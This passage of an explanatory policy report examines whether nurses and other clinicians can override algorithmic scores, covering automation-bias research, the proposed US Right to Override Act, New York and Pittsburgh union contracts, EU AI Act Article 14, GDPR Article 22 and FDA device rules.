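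The participants were mostly students and online workers with no professional knowledge of the task, and they could choose not to use the model. A nurse usually has to use her employer's score. If she distrusts it, she is more likely to work around it, as Mrs Hale's nurse was tempted to do. Officially allowing nurses to adjust the score slightly might reduce that temptation, although nobody in these experiments had a reason to falsify the inputs. A two-point adjustment would have been enough for Mrs Hale, who scored 28 and needed 30. But other nurses would presumably make the same adjustment, and the cut-off would in effect fall to 28 for their patients.

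If people are as content with a tiny adjustment as with a large one, as the table suggests, an employer could win its staff's cooperation by letting them make only changes too small to correct a serious error.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green's objection is similar but applies to laws as well as employers. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do this reliably, and that requiring them to try makes matters worse because it reassures the public about an algorithm that may be faulty and shifts blame from the officials who chose it to the staff who have to work with it.

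Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court praised such scores as reliable but required a warning about their possible errors, which gave judges contradictory guidance. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway.

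Green says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, but he does not want to leave decisions to software alone. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get approval after a public review. Missouri took a step in this direction when it published a draft of its home-care algorithm.

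Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and experiments with lay people, but later studies of clinicians mostly support him on automation bias. The main exception is the Allegheny County case, which he mentions only briefly. It also shows a gap in his proposal, because the fault arose after the county began using the software, and a review of the design beforehand could easily have missed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff need to be free to override the software because such faults are always possible.

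Removing the override doesn't force an agency to be more careful, either. Arkansas and Australia both took the decision away from assessors and kept defending their algorithms as objective or consistent. Claiming that a score treats everyone alike can legitimise a bad score, just as an override can.

Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of his argument, and it could apply to fixed scores as well as to those staff may change. A hospital that allows overrides could record how often staff use them and in which direction, then ask clinicians to review a sample without knowing which answer came from the nurse and which from the software. The hospital could then calculate r and p for its own wards. An agency that forbids overrides could let assessors record what they would have chosen, and check those answers in the same way before deciding that the software's score should be final.

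## Laws and union contracts on the right to override

An employer that lets nurses override a score can usually withdraw that permission with a memo. Australia's government withdrew one such permission by issuing a new edition of a manual. Legislators, courts and unions have tried to make these permissions harder to withdraw. Their rules bind different people, and some protect nurses much more than others.

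| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it secures | Who can enforce it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (US) | Employers of health professionals, including insurers | A clinician may decide against an output | Regulators, state attorneys general, and clinicians whose employers punish them | No, a bill |
| Hospital union contracts (US) | The hospital that signed | "Safeguards" on AI | The union | Yes |
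| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Someone can disregard or reverse an output | National authorities | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| Data protection law, Article 22 (EU) | Whoever makes an automated decision | Limits on decisions made without a person | Patients and data protection authorities | Yes |
| Device law (US) | Software makers | A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | The Food and Drug Administration | Yes |

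### What the Right to Override Act would let a clinician do

U.S. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *Right to Override Act* on 9 October 2025, with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut as cosponsor. The Senate referred the bill to its health committee. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require any employer of health professionals that uses decision-support software to adopt a policy on overrides. The policy must let a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges this appropriate for the patient or if the law requires it. Overriding means making a decision contrary to the output. The bill doesn't require her to prove that her decision was correct or to get a colleague's agreement.

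The bill would have helped Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert she thought was wrong because, by her account, she needed a doctor's approval to do otherwise. A hospital would struggle to defend that requirement under the bill, because the legal standard is the nurse's own judgement and a doctor may take a while to answer. But the right to override covers only a nurse's scope of practice, meaning the work their licence allows. Adam Hart could have refused to start the drip that he thought would harm his patient, but he could not have ordered the dopamine that she received instead.

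The bill covers workplaces from hospitals to school nurses' offices, and it includes home health aides. It also covers licensed staff who make coverage decisions for insurers. Case managers like those at naviHealth would therefore gain a right to depart from a predicted length of stay and some protection from performance targets. The existing insurer rules do not mention such targets.

In *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), Senator Markey's office argues that clinicians are "often unable to override AI decisions" or face sanctions if they do. The release gives no figure for "often". National Nurses United, which endorsed the bill, has surveyed its members on related questions, but those surveys can't provide a figure either. Beebe's and Hart's cases show that the problem exists, but the bill's supporters have not shown how common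 it is.

### Whether the bill covers a workload score

The bill applies to technology that supports decision-making with algorithms or models and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The algorithms or models must either be "based in clinical practice guidelines" or "derive relationships from training data".

Mrs Diaz, the invented patient recovering from bowel surgery, had a workload score of 33 that should have been 42. That score is an evaluation that supports a decision about staffing, and the definition doesn't require the decision to concern treatment. But software like Epic's adds up points under rules that a hospital may customise. If the hospital's managers chose the points themselves, the score is based on neither clinical guidelines nor training data, and the hospital could argue that the bill doesn't apply. A forecast of next week's patient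 numbers, fitted to past records, would easily meet that part of the definition. A court might read "based in" generously to avoid the odd result of protecting nurses from a statistical model but not from points that a manager made up. The hospital would reply that the bill itself calls these systems "clinical decision support".

If the bill does cover the score, the charge nurse can treat Mrs Diaz as a 42 and her employer can't punish her for it. But she still has too few nurses, and the bill does not require the hospital to send another. A right to decide what is "appropriate for the patient" is more useful for overriding one patient's score than for staffing a ward.

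Government scores also raise the questions of whether the bill's definition covers them and whether the decisions they inform are part of nursing. Tennessee's scale for nursing-home care comes from a state regulation, so it may fall outside the definition even though assessors can't change how many points it assigns. The Arkansas care groups would be covered if their designer derived them from records of past patients. Even then, the state could argue that a nurse who sets weekly hours of care is distributing a public benefit, which is not part of nursing. The nurses could answer that they set those hours until the end of 2015. The bill doesn't settle the argument, because it protects professional judgement without saying which decisions belong to the profession.

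A right to override that binds only a clinician's employer would have little effect on liver transplant rankings. A transplant surgeon's hospital would have to respect her judgement, but the order of patients is set by the national network, which doesn't employ her.

### The committee and the records

Each employer would also need a committee on its decision-support software. At least half of the members would have to be non-managers, and any union that represents the staff would have a place. The committee would advise on policy, meet at least once a quarter and report its findings. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could decline to adopt them. California's existing rule on staffing scores is stronger in this respect, because it requires a hospital to adjust its system within 30 days if the committee finds that changes are needed.

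Employers would have to teach staff how to use the software, how and when to override it, how its makers developed it, and where it may be biased or unreliable. This training could help staff recognize when to override, which a right to override doesn't do by itself. For example, a nurse who doesn't know that a sepsis model ignores leukaemia has less reason to question its alert about a patient with leukaemia.

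The bill's most unusual provision concerns override data, which it defines as any data on whether staff followed or departed from an output. The employer's policy must prohibit sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. Kaiser advice nurses described losing marks for going against their software, and a supervisor would find it harder to deduct marks without seeing who had overridden what. However, the bill doesn't define "sharing", so a hospital might claim that a manager who opens a report on her own staff isn't sharing data.

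If courts read the word broadly, the provision could make it harder to find out whether overrides help patients. A hospital could still publish totals, since the bill expressly lets employers review how well the software performs. It could also have clinicians judge a sample of overrides with the names removed. But on a ward with two night nurses, even a shift total may identify someone. And if nine in ten of one nurse's overrides were wrong, the hospital might not be allowed to compile the figures showing this.

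There are exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings, including malpractice claims. A nurse's manager might therefore be unable to see her record of overrides, while a lawyer for an injured patient could.

### What happens if the employer retaliates

Under the bill, an employer could not take adverse action against a professional for an override that followed the policy. Besides dismissal, adverse actions include a poor performance review, a more burdensome schedule, a lost promotion and a refusal of training. This list fits nurses' accounts better than a ban on dismissal alone would, since few of them report losing a job over an override.

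A clinician whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor or sue in federal court. For complaints to the department, the bill uses the rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee must show that her protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. This helps the nurse in a typical case, where she overrode the software but the employer could say it punished her for spending 17 minutes on the call.

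The department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or up to $769,870 for repeat violations. A court could award lost pay, up to triple damages, legal costs and temporary reinstatement, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each adverse action. If a nurse received 12 low monthly scores because of her overrides, and the court counted each one separately, the additional award would total $60,000 to $240,000. Contracts that force employees into private arbitration would not apply. Employees of state programmes that receive federal money could sue too, which matters at a state university hospital like UC Davis.

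Clinicians have a weaker remedy if the employer never adopts an override policy. They could complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which could impose penalties. A state attorney general could also sue, but clinicians themselves could sue only over retaliation.

The federal bill would also not protect her from patients' negligence claims over an override, or from discipline for following an output that turns out to be wrong. California's AB 2575, which the governor vetoed in September 2026, was meant to protect nurses whether they overrode an output or followed it, because they also get into trouble for agreeing with the software. The amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in April would have banned retaliation for either choice, but only if the employer's action was "based solely on" that choice. The word "solely" would have let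 an employer cite the length of the call as another reason. The federal bill is still better for a nurse who disagrees with the software.

### Objections to a legal right

Opponents of the Californian bill have made the most detailed objections, some of which also apply to the federal bill. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and insurers warned that the Californian bill would cover tools that clinicians have used successfully for years, such as medication alerts and established clinical scores. The coalition also predicted "perverse liability incentives" and damage to hospitals' oversight of quality. Three other groups, including the technology association TechNet, objected that the bill's definitions could extend to scheduling systems and note-taking software.

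Cost is a serious objection for small employers, because the federal bill doesn't exempt them. A doctor who employs one nurse and uses software to check for drug interactions would need a committee that meets quarterly. A hospital with 1,500 nurses could easily run the committee, but giving each nurse an hour's training would take 1,500 hours. That is a real expense, though hospitals ought to train people in software that affects patients whether or not a law requires it. The Californian coalition mainly objected to long written disclosures to staff, which the federal bill doesn't require.

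The concern about litigation is harder to dismiss. Under the federal bill, an employer that had to pay for a nurse's negligent override might be unable to discipline her for it if she acted within her scope of practice and sincerely believed the override was right for the patient. The employer would need other evidence that she was unsafe. A standard of reasonable professional judgement would let hospitals act on the worst cases, but it would also let them contest a nurse's judgement whenever they wanted to punish her for disagreeing. Markey's version protects nurses more simply, but it would also protect some bad ones.

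The remaining objection is that clinicians would make more mistakes. The Californian committee's analysis gives two examples, and a clinician would readily catch the error in only one. One hospital trained models on records of 15,000 pneumonia patients. In testing, one of the most accurate models recommended treating patients with asthma as outpatients, because they were less likely to die of pneumonia. They survived more often only because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care, and any competent clinician would override the recommendation. In the other example, a tool from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, underrated Black patients' needs because it predicted the cost of care, and hospitals had historically spent less on them. A doctor who saw one such patient could easily have found the score plausible. Researchers needed data on many patients to notice the pattern, and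 a right to override would have done little to reveal it.

The bill also treats every override alike. If missing a case does nine times as much harm as a needless review, a nurse should be at least 90% sure that a warning is false before canceling it, yet the bill would protect her at 51%. The Australian Senate's override bill avoids this by letting assessors raise a result but not lower it. That works for home-care hours, because extra hours rarely harm a patient, but it works badly for treatment. The fluid that the protocol called for might have killed Hart's patient, and a rule that protected only nurses who wanted to do more would not have protected Hart.

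### The contracts in New York and Pittsburgh

Unions have moved faster than Congress. On 12 January 2026 more than 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York hospital groups, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. They were represented by the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), which belongs to National Nurses United. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai stayed out for about a month, and those at NewYork-Presbyterian for 41 days. The main issues were staffing, health benefits and violence at work, but AI was also an issue.

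About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and the Mount Sinai hospitals reached agreements in early February. NYSNA announced that the deals "safeguard against artificial intelligence in their contracts for the first time". Members had ratified them by 11 February, according to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), but nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian voted down their own proposal and remained on strike. They received a new offer on 20 February, which also included AI safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

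"Safeguard" could mean anything from advance notice of new software to a veto over it. The union was a little more specific about its agreements with four hospitals that serve poorer New Yorkers, which settled before the strike. NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract* describes "model AI language" to ensure that "patients always have a real nurse" at the bedside. A hospital could comply by having a nurse present and still require that nurse to accept any result the software gives.

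Nurses' fears help explain the wording. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that two of the federal government's most senior health officials have promoted AI nurses for places that lack human ones. Some of the New York pickets carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse". National Nurses United is more hostile to AI than most American unions, many of which mainly ask for a say in how employers introduce it. Its leaders trace their suspicion to the electronic records that Kaiser began introducing in 2004, long before anyone marketed them as AI.

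In Pittsburgh, a different union, SEIU Healthcare PA, has won language closer to a right to override. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital voted on 26 October 2026 for a contract that covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and runs until 13 October 2029. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment".

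The ratios may turn out to be more useful than the judgement. If a contract guaranteed one nurse for every four patients, the hospital would have to send six nurses to the hypothetical ward of 24, even if late charting led the software to calculate that five were enough. Nobody would need to override anything. But the ward really needed seven nurses, and it would get the seventh only if somebody's clinical judgement counted towards staffing. The value of the Pittsburgh agreement depends on whether clinical judgement counts in this way.

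A contract has practical advantages over a statute. American unions can normally take a breach to an arbitrator, so an individual nurse doesn't have to find a lawyer or persuade a regulator. The parties can also write clauses for the software their hospital uses. But a contract protects only the staff it covers, and it expires. The federal bill would leave both contracts and state laws in place.

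### The dispute at Montefiore

Montefiore's contract was tested within months of the strike, when the hospital laid off 12 nurses who did utilization review, as Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. These nurses read patients' records and show insurers that the hospital's care is necessary. They are in effect the hospital's counterparts to the case managers at naviHealth. According to the union, software from the company Datavant took over their work.

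Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said she and her colleagues came back from the strike to find their workflow changed without explanation. About three months later, they all received 45 days' notice. She said the job often involved complex discussions of medication changes and discharge plans that would be hard for AI to handle.

Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, called the layoffs "a violation of the contract that we recently won". The hospital's spokesman, Joe Solmonese, said that the union's claims were "inaccurate and misleading" and that Montefiore invests in technology to get the best results for patients. The hospital describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

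The dispute may depend largely on the meaning of "nonclinical". If the contract protects clinical judgement or bedside nursing, Montefiore can argue that office reviewers provide neither. The union can argue that explaining to an insurer why a patient needs another week in hospital requires nursing knowledge. Both positions are reasonable, and the exact wording of the clause matters more than either side's statements to the press.

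The Right to Override Act would probably not have saved the 12 jobs. It stops an employer from dismissing a nurse for overriding an output, but nobody suggests that these nurses had overridden one. It also bars software from replacing the independent judgement of professionals the employer engages, but this doesn't cover the 12 because they no longer work there. A hospital that wants no overrides could lawfully remove the people entitled to make them. Only a clause about jobs or staffing would prevent that, and a union contract can include one, though the bill does not.

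### Article 14 of the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software rather than the clinician's job. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It also includes software that evaluates emergency calls, such as the program that analyzed dispatchers' calls in Copenhagen, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including healthcare.

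Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching such duties.

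On paper, Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers every power on the list from seeing a score to declining it. But those powers go to whoever the organisation assigns to oversight, who need not be the nurse with the patient. A hospital could require triage nurses to accept every level and assign a senior doctor to reverse the bad ones. A nurse who disagreed with a level could then only escalate it, and would depend on reaching the doctor. Article 14 also doesn't stop an employer from marking down a nurse who disagrees with the software too often. European whistleblower rules protect people who report a breach of the Act, but overriding a score is not reporting a breach.

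The Act also covers less than it seems to. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The definition would therefore cover a learned model like TriageGO but not a program that adds up the British early warning score, even if a hospital strictly enforced the total. The status of Australia's home-care algorithm would probably be disputed if it operated in Europe, because its department describes it as rules-based but its third layer contains regression equations. The American bill is broader on this point, since it covers software that follows clinical guidelines whether or not the software has learned anything. A nursing workload score probably falls outside the European list, because the entry on employment concerns software that allocates tasks according to workers' own behaviour or traits,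 and a workload score rates patients.

European nurses can't yet rely on Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Triage software is often a medical device, so its makers may claim the later date.

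### The SCHUFA ruling applied to triage

Another European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations used to have the easy answer that a person made the final decision and the computer only produced a score.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected much of that answer on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and said the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost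 every time. The judges worried that otherwise the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. People who lost care hours in Arkansas faced a similar problem.

Suppose a European emergency department uses software that sorts patients into five levels, and a nurse confirms each level with a click. A man with chest pain gets level 4 and waits five hours, which could significantly affect him. If the nurse clicks "confirm" without assessing him, the software has in substance made the decision, and the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that a court should treat it that way. The nurse has made the decision herself if she examines him, considers level 3 and settles on level 4.

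The two cases look identical in the hospital's data, so a court would need to know how much time she had, what information she could see and what happened to colleagues who disagreed. These facts would help the court determine who had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 similarly require a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

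It is unclear whether judges would extend the ruling this far. SCHUFA was a separate company that passed its score to a lender, and the case concerned a contract. A hospital usually runs the software and employs the nurse, so it can't send the patient to someone else for an explanation. The closer parallel is a telephone service such as England's NHS 111, where an untrained handler must accept the software's result. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, however. The handler's power to pass the call to a clinician would help such a service show that people are really involved.

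If a triage score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR allows it only in limited circumstances, and the conditions are tighter when it uses health data. The hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards for the patient. Someone who arrives unconscious can't consent, so a government that wanted binding triage software would have to legislate for it.

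The right in Article 22 belongs to the patient, so a nurse can't invoke it against her employer. But it gives the employer a reason to let her disagree with the algorithm's score. If a hospital punishes overrides until nobody makes them, it weakens its claim that people make the decisions, and a patient's lawyer could use staff performance reviews as evidence.

### What American device law secures

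In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. One condition is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient.

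In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA says that clinical decision support software or its labelling should state in plain language what the tool is for, which patients it suits, what data it uses, how its logic works and how it was tested. It should also point out missing data or other reasons for doubt in the particular patient's case. The agency is sceptical of software for urgent decisions, because a clinician may have no time to review anything. That concern is sensible for sepsis alerts and much of emergency triage. In other respects the guidance is more relaxed than the 2022 version. The FDA now says that it does not intend to enforce device rules merely because a tool offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

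The condition covers what the maker designs and discloses, and it puts no duty on the hospital that buys the software. Even if the maker explained a triage recommendation perfectly, the hospital could still instruct its nurses to follow it, including when the explanation shows a nurse that the level is wrong. Nurses also gain no authority if the software fails the condition. The FDA may then regulate the software as a device, but the agency's concern is whether it is safe and effective, not who makes the final decision on the ward.

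Understanding a model's score still has some value, because a nurse who can see that the model didn't account for a dialysis catheter can tell a doctor exactly that, and can better defend her objection if anyone later questions it. But a right to an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the explanation well. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians followed a biased model even when its explanations showed what was wrong with it.

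Many of the scores that clinicians can't change don't have to meet even this condition. The 2016 law separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility and for determining eligibility for health benefits. A hospital's staffing software probably fits the first description, and a Medicaid home-care score the second. The FDA doesn't regulate either tool, and the makers don't have to show a nurse how the tools work.
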